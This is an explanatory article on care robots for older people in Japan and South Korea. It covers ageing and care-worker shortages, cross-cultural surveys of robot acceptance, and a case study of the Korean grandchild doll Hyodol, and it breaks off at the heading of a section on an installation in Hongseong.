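# Care robots for older people in Japan and South Korea: how they are fitted to local culture, and what happens when they are used

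## What care robots are, and why Japan and South Korea use them

A care robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts to help an older person or a caregiver. The term covers both a doll that talks to a widow living alone and reminds her to take her pills, and a motorised frame that lifts a frail man from his bed. *Care Robots for Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies of robots for older people living at home and found no consensus on how to define or classify them. Much of the research concerns socially assistive robots, which help through conversation, touch, reminders or company but do no physical work.

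Japan and South Korea have introduced more robots into the care of older people than most other countries have. Commentators often attribute this to culture, saying that Japanese and Korean people feel at ease with robots. Designers in both countries have also tried cultural adaptation, which means changing a robot's language, content, manner, role or place in the care system to suit what a group of users expects. A mismatch occurs when a robot's design is based on false assumptions about its users or their care.

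### The main kinds

Companion dolls and animals are small, usually soft, and react to touch or speech. Hyodol, a Korean doll designed as a grandchild character, talks. Paro, a Japanese robot shaped like a white baby seal, moves and makes seal-like sounds but doesn't speak. Humanoid robots can lead group activities. Pepper, which is about 1.2 metres tall and has a tablet on its chest, runs exercise sessions, songs and quizzes in care homes that staff would otherwise have to lead.

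Lifting aids take over some of the heavy work. Hug, from the Japanese manufacturer Fuji, supports a person's upper body and brings them from sitting to standing, so that one caregiver can move them from bed to wheelchair. Monitoring sensors are the least robot-like of the four kinds. Nemuri Scan, from the Japanese company Paramount Bed, is a thin sensor under the mattress that detects body movement and shows night staff on a screen who is asleep, awake or out of bed. It has no face or voice, but Japanese policy counts such devices as care robots.

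Few of these machines do much physical work in private homes. In the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, older people and caregivers hoped for help with moving about, washing and monitoring health, but most of the robots could do little more than switch off an appliance, dispense medicine or play a simple clapping game. Robots' ability to converse has improved faster, because makers can now connect them to a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can hold an open conversation. In one trial in the review, a robot running on GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, struggled to keep up a coherent and engaging conversation with older people. Language models have improved so much since then that this result is a poor guide to what a robot built today could do.

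### Ageing, living alone and the shortage of care workers

In September 2026, Japan had 36.24 million people aged 65 or over, a record 29.6% of its population, according to Xinhua's *Proportion of people aged 65 or older in Japan hits record high* (2026). The country's population research institute expects the share to reach 34.8% by 2040. Japan's current share is the highest of any country with more than 40 million people, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s elderly population makes up record 29%, highest among other nations* (2026).

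South Korea's population is younger than Japan's but is ageing faster. The share of people aged 65 or over passed 20% only in 2025. By 2026 it had reached 21.6%, or 11.12 million people, and the statistics ministry projects 30% in 2036 and more than 40% in 2050, according to The Korea Times' *1 in 5 South Koreans aged 65 and older in 2026* (2026). There are now about 31 Koreans aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 15 to 64. The ministry projects that this will rise to 50 in 2036 and just over 100 in 2066, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's elderly population reaches 21.6 pct amid rapid population aging* (2026).

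Fewer older people in Japan also live with their children and grandchildren. Among households with an older member, the share with three generations fell from 44.8% in 1986 to 5.8% in 2025, according to the national household survey by Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. The same survey found that 9.3 million people aged 65 or over lived alone in 2025, or 23.2% of the age group, up from 10.1% in 1986. Japan's Cabinet Office gives a lower figure for 2025, 8.2 million, and projects 10.8 million by 2050. Family carers are often old themselves. In 37.1% of Japanese households where one member cares for another, both are 75 or older.

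About 2.5 million older Koreans live alone, based on The Korea Times' figures that 6.5 million households have an older head and 38% of those have a single member. Both countries, especially Korea, have inherited the ideal of filial piety (*hyo* in Korean), the Confucian duty of children to honour and look after their parents. Practice has moved away from this ideal, at least financially. In 2024, only 13.1% of older Koreans relied on children or other relatives for their living costs, while 74.7% supported themselves or relied on a spouse, up 16.2 percentage points from ten years earlier, according to *More older Koreans cover own living costs as support from children declines* (Jun, 2026). Korean officials also worry about "lonely deaths", in which someone dies alone and nobody finds the body for a long time. They counted more than 3,920 in 2024, including deaths of younger adults, the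 most since records began in 2017, according to the AFP report *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (Geo News, 2026).

The supply of paid care has not kept up with demand. Japan's health ministry estimated in 2024 that the country had 2.15 million care workers in fiscal 2022 and would need 2.72 million by fiscal 2040, about 570,000 more. By 2023, the government was offering subsidies to foreigners who took care jobs, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japan's Elderly Population Nears 30%, Record High... Care Workforce Shortage Emergency*. For South Korea, the Bank of Korea estimated in 2024 that health and care services were short of 190,000 workers in 2022 and would be short of at least 380,000 by 2032. These projections largely assume that care will keep taking as many hours of human work as it does now, but governments hope machines will reduce those hours.

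Need alone does not explain why Japan and South Korea use care robots, though. Italy and Germany rank next after Japan in The Straits Times' list of major countries by share of people aged 75 or over, but neither has bought care robots on a comparable scale. Industrial policy explains part of the difference. Japan's government made nursing care a target field of its national robot strategy in 2015, and public money pays for many of the devices in both Japan and South Korea.

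### Two routes to the user

Both countries have long-term care insurance, a compulsory public insurance that pays for much of the care of frail older people. Japan's scheme began in fiscal 2000 and South Korea's in 2008. In Japan, users pay 10%, 20% or 30% of the cost of a service, depending on income, and the average monthly premium has risen from ¥2,911 to ¥6,225 since the scheme began, according to *Living with the Reality of Dementia* on Nippon.com. *Japan's Nursing Care Expenditure Reaches Record ¥12 Trillion* (2026), on the same site, reports that spending reached ¥12.2 trillion in fiscal 2025, nearly three times the figure for fiscal 2001. It also reports that 7.6 million people were officially certified as needing care in April 2026, and that 5.9 million of them were using services.

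In Japan, the typical buyer of a care robot is a care home funded mainly by long-term care insurance. The government sets the fees, so a home that cannot find staff cannot raise its prices to pay higher wages. It can apply for a public subsidy that covers part of the price of a device. The manager chooses the device, the staff operate it, and the residents seldom have a say. It therefore makes sense for the home to ask first whether a device reduces strain on the staff's backs or saves them a round of bedroom checks at night.

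In South Korea, municipalities and welfare centres lend devices to older people who live alone, often through home-visit caregivers, who see them regularly and are often on temporary contracts with a welfare centre. Districts of Seoul and the city of Yongin, south of the capital, hand out such devices. Besides Hyodol, these include a smiling robot from the company Wonderful Platform and dolls from the firm Mr Mind. Some devices are also meant to detect signs of a lonely death. Officials fund them out of concern about isolation and about people whom nobody checks on. Recipients pay little or nothing, but they have no nurse nearby when a device breaks or says something strange at night.

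The two routes overlap. Hyodol's maker told AFP that about 14,500 of the dolls were in use in South Korea, including dolls that governments rent out, dolls that individuals own and dolls in nursing homes. The difference still affects how to read the evidence, because each route may judge success differently. A Japanese home may count a lifting aid as a success if fewer staff go off sick, whatever the residents feel about it, while a Korean city may be satisfied if a doll's user is less lonely, even if her caregiver works just as many hours.

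### What designers can adapt

A care robot's language and content are the easiest things to change because they are mostly software. They include the words, songs, stories, festivals and foods that come up in conversation. Kim Ji-hee, who heads the company that makes Hyodol, interviewed older Koreans for years and used what they told her to write scripts for the doll.

A robot's manner is harder to get right, including how it greets people, how politely it speaks, and whether it touches them or invites touch. Korean verb endings mark the speaker's respect for the listener, so a robot that speaks Korean has to use some level of politeness, and a script written in English doesn't indicate which. Hyodol is programmed to ask its owner to pat its head or hold its hand, which might please some people but embarrass others.

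Designers also choose the robot's role, and can present much the same electronics as a nurse, a pet, a servant or a child. Kim chose a child who depends on its owner, reasoning that many older Koreans spent their lives working for their families and feel empty once nobody needs them.

The human care arranged around a robot includes who brings the device and explains it, who sees its data, and who comes when something is wrong. Hyodol's users agree beforehand that certain recordings about their sleep, mood, meals and pain may go to their welfare workers. A programmer can quickly rewrite a greeting, but only a municipality or a care home can decide that someone will read those recordings and act on them. A robot that speaks perfect Korean in a role its owner loves can therefore still be a serious mismatch if its midnight alarm goes to an office that opens at nine.

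All four kinds of change are open to the objection that generalisations about a culture may not fit the person using the robot. Some older Koreans never wanted grandchildren, and some do not want a robot to remind them of grandchildren who do not visit.

One answer to this is co-design, in which future users and caregivers help decide what is built, as well as testing the finished product. Designers involve them while the robot is still a sketch or a rough prototype, ask what it should and must not do, change it, and come back with the next version. Interviews like Kim's are a valuable source of material, but they are not co-design by themselves, because the designer still makes the choices. In co-design, a participant's objection must be able to change the product. The choice of participants also matters, because healthy volunteers who enjoy workshops may want something quite different from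 a person with dementia, or from the caregiver who will have to charge the battery.

### How researchers measure acceptance

Acceptance means willingness to use a robot, and researchers measure it in three ways. The most common is a questionnaire. A standard one comes from the Almere model, which Marcel Heerink and colleagues published in 2010. They started from an existing theory of why people adopt new technology, much of which had been tested on office workers using software, and added factors that seemed to matter when older people use a machine that behaves socially. Respondents rate how far they agree that the robot would be useful to them, that it is easy to use, that they enjoy it, that they would trust its advice, and that they are afraid of breaking it. In the model, these beliefs and others, such as what friends and family think, influence people's intention to use the robot, which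 in turn predicts actual use.

Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern across the studies they reviewed. People's views of a robot's usefulness and ease of use influenced whether they accepted it, as did their gender, education and experience with technology. People of lower socioeconomic status were less accepting in one study, and people generally reacted more warmly to smaller, animal-like robots than to humanoids. But much of this evidence comes from people who had never lived with a robot. For one of the reviewed studies, Wu showed 15 older Europeans pictures of 26 robots. Reactions to pictures are first impressions, and people may also be polite about a device when the interviewer has brought it.

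Usage records avoid the problem of people giving polite answers. The robot logs how often and for how long someone touches it or talks to it, so researchers can see whether use falls as the novelty fades. The log cannot show whether a conversation did any good, or whether a visiting neighbour was the one talking. The simplest measure is whether people keep the robot or give it back. This reflects a real decision, though someone may keep a doll in a cupboard to avoid offending the caregiver who brought it. None of these three methods measures health, and a person can love a robot and still be as depressed as before.

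### Why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

Many trials of care robots are single-arm studies, which measure one group before and after, with no comparison group. For example, a welfare centre might give dolls to thirty people chosen for their high scores on the GDS-S, the 15-question short form of the Geriatric Depression Scale, on which higher scores mean more symptoms. If their average falls from 9 to 7 over three months, the study can't show how much of that drop the dolls caused.

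Other things could have produced the same fall. The centre chose people at a bad moment, and unusually high scores tend to be lower the next time whatever anyone does (regression to the mean). Scores may also have fallen because winter turned to spring. Somebody installed the doll, telephoned to ask how it was going and returned with a questionnaire, and for a person who sees hardly anyone, that contact may have helped more than the doll. If ten others gave their dolls back and dropped out, the average covers only people who liked the doll enough to keep it.

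A randomised controlled trial deals with most of this by assigning people by chance to the robot or to a comparison group, so the seasons, bad moments and lucky recoveries affect both groups about equally. If the comparison group in the example went from 9 to 8 without a doll, the doll accounts for (9 − 7) − (9 − 8) = 1 point of the change. If the comparison group gets nothing, the trial measures the combined effect of the doll and the attention. Giving that group the same number of visits comes closer to measuring the effect of the doll alone. Even then, everyone knows whether they have a robot, so answers about mood may still reflect what people hoped for.

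The studies of robots in private homes that Lee and colleagues reviewed mostly used randomised designs or weaker comparisons, and they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Lee and colleagues give the studies' usual length as three to eight weeks in one passage and three to eight months in another. The difference matters because benefits seen over a few weeks may be due to the robot's novelty.

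A trial that compares a culturally adapted robot with ordinary care can show that the robot helps, but not that the adaptation contributes to the benefit. To test the adaptation, researchers must also give some participants the same robot without it. Without that comparison, a good result for a doll that plays a Korean grandchild could equally be due to a benefit that any talking doll would bring.

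## Surveys of whether Japanese and Korean people welcome robots more than others

Candi Cann argues in *What America Could Learn From Asia's Robot Revolution* that Japanese and Korean people view robots positively and that American fears of a machine apocalypse do not exist in Asia. She attributes the difference to religion, arguing that Korean shamanism and Japanese Shinto allow for a spirit in an object, whereas Americans with a Protestant heritage regard a robot as soulless.

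If she is right, surveys should find that Japanese and Korean respondents like robots much more than others do, and the gap should vary with religious belief. Researchers have compared countries in this way for more than twenty years, and their results differ depending on the country, the robot and how people are asked.

### Korean, American and Turkish answers

The figures that Cann quotes come from Lee and Šabanović's *Culturally Variable Preferences for Robot Design and Use* (2014). In an online survey, they asked 73 people in Seoul, 99 in the United States and 46 in Istanbul where they would want robots, what robots should look like and what role robots should play.

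Koreans wanted a robot's help much more than Americans did. On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("to a great extent"), Koreans' average wish for that help was 4.01 at home and 4.07 in a hospital, against 2.78 and 3.02 for Americans. But the Turkish averages, 3.76 and 4.04, were close to the Korean ones, so East Asian religion cannot fully explain the difference.

In the best-known result, respondents could tick any number of social roles for a robot, including assistant, servant, pet, teacher and companion, or "no social role, robots are just tools". Only 8% of Koreans ticked the "tools" option, hence the often-quoted figure that 92% of Koreans gave robots a social role. Among Americans, 53% ticked it, but 64% chose "assistant", so at least 17% must have ticked both. The headline figures therefore overstate the difference between the two countries.

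Koreans mostly wanted a helper, with about 77% choosing "assistant" and 56% "servant". Only 25% chose "companion", which was not significantly different from the 17% of Americans and 26% of Turks who did. The 25% matters more than the 92% for the care of older people, because many of the robots used there are companions. Koreans also rated grandparents as less likely than fathers, mothers or children to interact with a robot at home.

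Lee and Šabanović recruited by word of mouth. Their respondents were about 34 years old on average, all had finished high school, and 70 of the 99 Americans lived in one university town in Indiana. The survey therefore shows what some young, educated city dwellers thought in the early 2010s, but is weak evidence of what older Koreans thought.

### Japanese attitudes since 2005

Much of the research on Japan uses the Negative Attitude toward Robots Scale, a 14-item questionnaire about interacting with robots, their influence on society and the emotions they arouse. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues gave it to Chinese, Dutch and Japanese respondents in 2005, and the Japanese were the most worried about robots' influence on society. In 2007 the team added Americans, Germans and Mexicans. Americans were the most positive about interacting with robots, and the Japanese were again concerned, particularly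 about the emotions robots arouse. The team suggested that Japanese people might know more about robots' shortcomings because they saw robots more often. Many respondents came from groups with a special interest, such as online robot forums, so neither study is strong evidence about the general public.

MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, looked for attitudes people might not admit to by giving a questionnaire and an implicit association test to 479 staff of Indiana University and 237 of Osaka University. In this test, people use two keys to sort pictures and words as fast as they can. Someone who is quicker when robots share a key with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones presumably associates robots with unpleasantness, whatever they write on a questionnaire.

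Because 95% of the Japanese respondents were men, the fairest comparison is between Japanese and American men. On the questionnaire, both groups preferred people to robots, but the Japanese preference was weaker by about half a point on a seven-point scale. On the implicit test, the two groups had identical scores, which showed a moderate preference for people. On a further test, both groups linked weapons more with robots than with people, the Americans slightly more so. MacDorman and colleagues warn that an implicit test may pick up associations from the surrounding culture that a person does not endorse, so it does not measure what people "really" think.

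Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022) compared Japanese and Dutch people in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*. Japanese respondents were more positive on the questionnaire, but the implicit test showed no difference. Only 162 of the 389 Japanese people recruited completed both parts, so the sample may lean towards people interested in the subject. The earlier studies the team reviewed conflicted. In some, Japanese respondents were more positive than British or Korean ones, while in another they trusted and accepted robots less than Germans did. The gap between Japanese and Korean respondents is a reason not to treat the two countries as a single culture that welcomes robots.

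The most recent comparison also contradicted the stereotype that Japanese people are more welcoming to robots. Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, showed 176 Germans and 169 Japanese a picture of a cleaning robot about a metre high and asked whether they would accept such robots in their city. Average acceptance was 5.74 out of 7 among Germans and 5.44 among Japanese. Japanese respondents also reported more fear (2.77 against 2.21), a greater sense of physical threat (3.27 against 2.52) and less experience with robots, though they expected to enjoy an encounter slightly more.

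These differences may partly reflect how people fill in questionnaires. The Japanese average was closer to the middle of the scale than the German one on almost every item, whether favourable or unfavourable to the robot. Survey researchers have often found that Japanese respondents avoid the ends of a scale. This habit would make Japanese people look less enthusiastic on favourable items and more fearful on unfavourable ones, even if they felt the same as Germans.

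Some evidence from care workers supports the stereotype that Japanese people welcome robots more than others do. A study covered in the review *Nursing Staff’s Perspectives of Care Robots for Assisted Living Facilities* found that Finnish staff were significantly more afraid than Japanese staff that robots would make care inhuman and increase loneliness. The Japanese staff were more likely to believe that robots could reduce anxiety and loneliness.

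### What goes with willingness to use a home-care robot

A survey led from Chiba University was about the care of older people at home. In *A comparative study to elucidate factors explaining willingness to use home-care robots*, Ide, Suwa and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 525 people in Japan, 163 in Ireland and 170 in Finland, collected between November 2018 and February 2019. The respondents were older adults, family caregivers and home-care professionals. They saw pictures and a short definition of home-care robots and answered 48 questions, and the researchers looked for the answers that best predicted willingness to use one.

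Three answers predicted willingness in all three countries: an interest in news about robots, a positive impression of robots, and willingness to take part in their research and development. Other predictors in Japan were the importance of convenience and the hope that a robot would help older people move about. In Ireland, the hope that the robot would alert family or support workers when something unexpected happened was a predictor, and in Finland the robot's design was. The predictors explained between 38% and 53% of the variation in willingness, depending on the country.

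The survey does not support the idea of a uniquely Japanese relationship with robots, since the shared predictors of willingness to use a robot were generally stronger than the local ones. However, it is less informative than it looks, because people with a positive impression of robots would be expected to be more willing to use one. The results also show what distinguishes willing from unwilling people within each country, not which country is most willing. Some 60% of the Japanese respondents were care professionals and only a third were older adults, while 62% of the Irish respondents were older adults. The researchers also had to leave out 133 of the 296 Irish respondents, who had not answered the question about willingness.

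### Animism, fiction and promotion as explanations

Animism is the belief that natural objects, and perhaps man-made ones, have souls or spirits. Robot engineers in Japan often told MacDorman and colleagues that it was a reason their country accepted robots, but none admitted to believing in it. When Lee and Šabanović measured such beliefs, Turkish respondents agreed most strongly that a tree has a soul (4.35 out of 5), while Koreans were near the midpoint (2.93) and Americans lower (2.14). No group thought that a robot could have a soul. Belief that trees have souls was not associated with a preference for humanlike robots, and religious affiliation was not associated with any design preference.

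Religion may still matter in less direct ways. Ikari, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Religion-Related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, found that religion-related values affected moral attitudes to robots differently in the United States and Japan. Some researchers use animism to explain a difference without measuring it. In *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance*, for example, Chinese participants perceived a service robot as more human than Americans did, and the researchers attributed this to animism based on earlier literature.

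In the survey by Lee and Šabanović, views on etiquette predicted willingness to have a robot at home better than beliefs about souls did. People who thought a robot should bow correctly, or use respectful language to older adults, were more willing to have one (correlations of 0.42 and 0.36). The correlations pool all three countries, so they may partly reflect Koreans' high scores on both etiquette and willingness.

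A second explanation is that Japanese comics and cartoons gave children friendly robots such as Astro Boy, while Hollywood gave them threatening ones such as the Terminator. Among Lee and Šabanović's respondents, 91% of Koreans knew Astro Boy, against 66% of Americans, and Americans thought the media portrayed robots more negatively. But knowing Astro Boy correlated only weakly (0.29) with accepting a robot at home. Only 11% of Turks had heard of him, yet Turks were nearly as willing as Koreans to have a robot in the house.

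The third explanation is that governments and companies have encouraged people to like robots. Ide and colleagues draw on anthropological research to argue that the Japanese had no inborn liking for robots, and that government, industry and universities have worked to make society robot-friendly. Their finding about robot news fits this argument only loosely, because interest in such news predicted willingness more strongly in Ireland than in Japan, and people who already like robots may read more about them.

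Newspaper coverage offers some evidence of what the Japanese public has read about care robots. *Hopes and fears regarding care robots* analysed 545 articles that five newspapers published between January 2001 and September 2020. Japan's Yomiuri Shimbun published 281 of them, Le Monde 94, Hong Kong's Ming Pao 74, The Times 71 and The Irish Times 25. The Yomiuri's coverage rose sharply in 2013, when the Japanese government included a five-year plan for care robots in its growth strategy, and again in 2017. Many of its articles covered industrial policy, regional development and robot exhibitions.

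The papers' tone differed most on ethics. French and British articles raised the fear that robots would isolate older people, confuse them or take caregivers' jobs. Such concerns were very rare in the Yomiuri, where a company chief worried instead about a shortage of engineers. The Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro told the paper that people who are shy or live alone can talk to a robot without hesitation. He presented robots as a remedy for the isolation that European writers feared they would cause. Articles in all the foreign papers also portrayed Japan as the land of robots.

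This is good evidence that promotion reached the Japanese public, but not that it changed anyone's mind. One newspaper cannot represent a country's press, and the researchers note that readers in East Asia and Europe may expect different things from a newspaper. They included no Korean paper, so for South Korea the explanation rests mainly on the government's long promotion of service robots.

Two other explanations are more practical. MacDorman and colleagues point out that Japanese companies that installed robots tended to retrain workers, while American companies more often dismissed them, so Japanese workers had less reason to resent the machines. The other explanation is that people are embarrassed to ask another person for help. *Effectiveness of Social Behaviors for Autonomous Wheelchair Robot to Support Elderly People* cites surveys in which more than 60% of older Japanese people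 were positive about robots that give physical help. One main reason was that they felt less hesitant about asking a robot than a human caregiver. This motive doesn't depend on a belief in spirits, and it could be just as strong among older people in other countries.

### Nationality and individual values

Comparing countries assumes that the people in each have something relevant in common. Marchesi, Roselli and Wykowska (2021), in *Cultural Values, but not Nationality, Predict Social Inclusion of Robots*, tested this with 57 British and 58 Chinese people. Participants first completed a questionnaire that included a measure of collectivism, meaning loyalty to one's group and a wish for harmony within it. Each then played an online ball-tossing game with two other characters, a man and the humanoid robot iCub, and had half a second to decide whom to throw to.

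People with higher collectivism scores threw to the robot more often, whether they were British or Chinese. Each extra point on the score raised the odds of choosing the robot by about 16%, so a collectivist British player was more likely to include the robot than an individualist Chinese player. But the researchers discarded 43% of the throws because players had pressed a key too quickly to have made a real choice. Including a cartoon robot in a game is also very different from accepting a machine's help getting out of the bath, and none of the participants were Japanese or Korean.

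Nationality did matter in other parts of the same experiment. Chinese participants who credited robots with more of a mind threw to iCub less often, but British participants showed no such pattern. Chinese participants also saw the man and the robot as less close to each other than British participants did. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which American and Chinese participants differed over how much a robot should do on its own initiative. *Understanding Cultural Preferences for Social Robots* (Korn, Akalin and Gouveia, 2021) surveyed 794 people in Germany, Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia and found different preferences even among countries with similar cultural backgrounds.

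These results are compatible if nationality affects what manners and initiative people expect from a robot more than whether they want one. A designer who knows that a user is Korean could then make a reasonable first guess about polite speech, but would still have to ask whether the user wants a robot at home.

### What older Koreans and caregivers want

Recent Korean surveys cover particular tasks, which is more useful to designers than measuring general attitudes. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Kyung Hee University's AgeTech Research Institute surveyed 104 people aged 65 or over who lived in the community, and that between August and September it surveyed 115 nursing-home workers. It asked both groups about "physical AI", meaning machines that perceive their surroundings and move.

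The older people mostly wanted safety. Of them, 32.7% chose safety checks while they used the bathroom or bathed, 30.8% chose help getting to the bathroom at night, and 30.8% chose protection against memory lapses, such as leaving the gas on, forgetting to lock the door or wandering off. The nursing-home workers most often chose support for residents while walking, to prevent falls (39.1%). They rated moving and transferring residents as their heaviest task, at 72.3 points out of 100.

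Both groups want to prevent falls, but they might disagree about how. Among the older people, 41.3% thought a robot would be hard to use, 31.7% disliked the idea of one touching their body, and 29.8% feared that fewer people would visit them. Helping someone to walk or get out of bed usually involves touch, so many older people would be uncomfortable with the machines that workers most want. However, the two groups were considering different situations, and a person who still lives independently may feel differently about a lifting machine once the alternative is waiting for two members of staff.

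*Preferences and Expectations for Home Robot Tasks*, another Korean survey, also found that older people were more willing to use home robots for repetitive chores and emergencies than for company. The talking dolls that Korean municipalities lend out can raise an alarm but cannot steady someone on the way to the bathroom. Londoño and colleagues surveyed 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about four kinds of care robot and found priorities similar to those of the Korean nursing-home workers. Caregivers in all three countries were generally positive, and they favoured robots for fetching supplies and heavy physical work over robots for tasks that depend on personal contact.

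### Why a stated attitude is weak evidence of use in care

The Almere model links attitudes to use by way of intention, but in care several things can weaken this link. One is that survey respondents have usually only imagined the robot or seen it on a screen, as in the surveys by Zeng and colleagues and Lee and Šabanović. Someone who likes the idea of a robot may dislike living with one that needs charging, mishears words and greets them at 6 a.m.

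People may also repeat what they think their culture believes. MacDorman and colleagues note that the Japanese see themselves collectively as friendly to robots, so a respondent with no firm opinion may give that answer. They suggest the same person might feel quite differently on seeing a robot turn their grandmother over in a hospital bed. Such answers could explain why Japanese respondents have sometimes seemed more positive on questionnaires than on implicit tests.

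Survey respondents are often not the people who would live with the robot. In the 2026 survey by Zeng and colleagues, only five of the 169 Japanese respondents were 75 or older. Even an older person's opinion may not determine whether a robot is used, because a care home or municipality usually chooses the device.

Public goodwill does not make a care robot useful. Ide and colleagues report that Japanese makers stopped developing or selling several eagerly awaited care robots because the robots could not meet the needs of care settings, despite years of government support. Heavily publicised care robots also failed to sell in Finland, where two surveys found negative views of robots in older people's care.

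## Hyodol: a Korean doll designed as a grandchild

Thousands of older Koreans have lived with Hyodol, so it offers better evidence than opinion surveys do of how a culturally adapted robot fares in people's homes. In *The Robotic Multi-Care Network*, Shin and Jeon (2024) call it arguably the best-known robot for older people's care in South Korea. The two researchers, from the Korean university KAIST, began studying the doll in 2020. They attended staff training, handover ceremonies and installations, and interviewed employees of the manufacturer (also called Hyodol), welfare managers, home-visit caregivers and older people.

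### A child who needs looking after

The name Hyodol combines *hyo*, filial piety, with "doll". According to Heo's *Grandma, let's listen to music together*, the company makes a boy, Hyodoli, and a girl with pigtails, Hyosuni. Both are soft stuffed dolls about half a metre tall that represent seven-year-olds.

The founder, Kim Ji-hee, worked at LG Electronics for ten years and set up a consulting firm in 2009. There she ran a memoir project for older people, which gave her a close view of their daily lives. According to Hyodol's *History*, the firm surveyed older people living alone in Seoul, Goyang, Ulsan and New Jersey in 2015 and had a prototype a year later.

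One widow Kim interviewed had become estranged from her children over money. She lived alone with four fridges and three washing machines because the children stored their belongings in her home. Kim told the news agency AFP that the interviews revealed the pain of having nobody to tell about a bad day or a good one (*South Korea turns to AI dolls to combat elderly loneliness*, Malay Mail, 2026). Many interviewees also spoke fondly of a parent or mentor, which led Kim to design a grandchild who would love its owner unconditionally. But someone who misses a parent or a teacher might prefer the voice of a wise elder to that of a seven-year-old, and Kim's account of the interviews doesn't rule this out.

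Kim also deliberately made the doll needy, which TaiwanPlus' *S. Korea Turns to AI Dolls To Keep Older People Company* describes as putting users into "caretaker" mode. This fits awkwardly with a name taken from filial piety, since a seven-year-old is too young to look after an older person. In practice, the doll does a little of what a dutiful daughter might do by giving reminders, and its requests also give the older person a child to comfort.

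Jung and Kim (2026), in *AI Robots and Dolls for Elderly Care*, argue that the doll's small body, soft fabric and childish voice make users want to nurture it. They also think that people follow a reminder more readily when it sounds like concern, such as when the doll says it is worried that its owner has not eaten yet. Their evidence is the language of seven users who lived alone and had kept the doll for at least five months, so the argument is plausible but untested. Yoon, Lee and Sohn (2026), in *Dual impacts of anthropomorphic relationships with companion robots at home*, found that mutual care gave users warmth but could also make them anxious.

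Jung and Kim worry that a doll named after filial piety could make it seem normal to hand a family's duties to a machine. Oh Sun-hwa, a nurse who recommended Hyodol to one of her patients, told AFP that relatives might visit less if they felt the device was looking after their parents. The mayor of Asan came close to welcoming this at a handover ceremony in April 2021, during the pandemic, saying that meeting Hyodol would be safer and more helpful for older people than meeting their children and grandchildren. None of this is evidence that families do visit less.

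### Scripts, songs and sensors

Kim wrote one of the earliest scripts for when the owner comes home. In a childish voice, the doll says, "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day," and begs to come along next time. It also asks to share a snack, which it cannot eat.

In 2021 the doll had seven sensors, including ones on the head, neck, hands and feet, and about 7,000 scripted lines, according to Kim Heeyoon's *AI Companion Robot Hyodol Caring for Elderly Living Alone*. Stroking its head or back triggers a phrase. A motion sensor also lets the doll start talking when its owner moves about or comes in. The founder considers this its main advantage over a smart speaker, which speaks only when given a command. This feature matters for the doll's users, whose average age was 82 in 2023, according to Aju Korea Daily.

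A caregiver or relative enters the owner's routine in a phone app, and the doll can then remind the owner about more than 30 daily events, including meals, medicine and clinic visits. After a reminder to take pills, the doll asks the owner to squeeze its hand when finished, and responds to the squeeze by saying "Well done". The squeeze does not confirm that the owner took the pills.

In the city of Uijeongbu, holding the doll's hand for more than three seconds sent an emergency message to a guardian or official, according to Smart City Korea's *Delivered AI companion robot (Hyodol) to households living alone in Jangam-dong, Uijeongbu-si*. The hand's functions may differ between versions of the doll. If one version combined them, a long affectionate squeeze could send a false alarm.

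What the doll says and plays is the most recognisably Korean part of its design. It plays religious chants and trot, a sentimental style of Korean popular song that many older people grew up with. It asks quiz questions meant to exercise memory, and in 2023 it could speak in five regional dialects. In its small talk, it says it wants to eat sweet potatoes.

The company treats these local details as replaceable. By 2023 it had English, Mandarin and Japanese versions and was planning a Dutch one. Kim Ji-hee told Aju Korea Daily that the sweet potatoes would have to be replaced with other foods in Dutch or Spanish versions, and that older people in Muslim countries might love a doll that recited the Quran. Her examples were all words, foods and scripture. She did not mention changing the doll's role as a needy grandchild, which rests on a much more specific idea of what older people miss.

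For years Hyodol could talk but could not understand speech. Lee Ye-seul, the company's head of overseas marketing, said in 2023 that the dolls could ask questions and make small talk but could not interpret the answers. The role of a needy child suits this limitation, because a request or an endearment sounds right whatever the owner replies. For example, during one of Shin and Jeon's visits, a doll announced that it had had a nightmare, and its owner, an 84-year-old woman whom they call Eun-Jeong, told it not to worry because she was there.

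The company launched a second-generation doll in 2023 and licensed speech software from Microsoft in 2024. By August 2025 a municipality was giving residents a version running on ChatGPT, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025). The 2026 doll combines ChatGPT with Kim's scripts.

With the scripted doll, Kim's team could check every line before an owner heard it. A language model composes its replies on the spot, so the team can restrict what it talks about but cannot read each sentence in advance. Shin and Jeon studied the scripted doll, so their findings may not all apply to the current one.

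### What older people decided

Older people had contact with the project at almost every stage. Besides the memoir project and the 2015 survey, the company tested a prototype in Goyang and the Yeongdeungpo district of Seoul in 2016 and placed dolls in about 50 households in 2017. It also took part in a "living lab", where products are tested with their intended users, at a centre for older people in Seongnam.

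Neither the company's accounts nor Shin and Jeon's fieldwork mentions a feature that older people chose, or one that the company dropped because of their objections. In a profile on a Korean robot-industry website, Hyodol states that for five years it did "everything in-house from research design to concept creation", through to production and sales. On this evidence, older people provided material and tested the result while Kim and her staff made the decisions, which makes Hyodol a case of careful user research but not of co-design.

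The needs of welfare staff shaped the doll from the start. Kim writes in Hyodol's *Team* that in 2015 she was asking how to help social workers who care for older people living alone. Her answer was to bring warmth into the home and give guardians immediate access to data about the person's daily life, collected in the background. Welfare centres and local governments have since acquired more than 90% of the dolls. They choose who receives a doll and still legally own it, so the user may not sell it or give it away.

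### An installation in Hongseong

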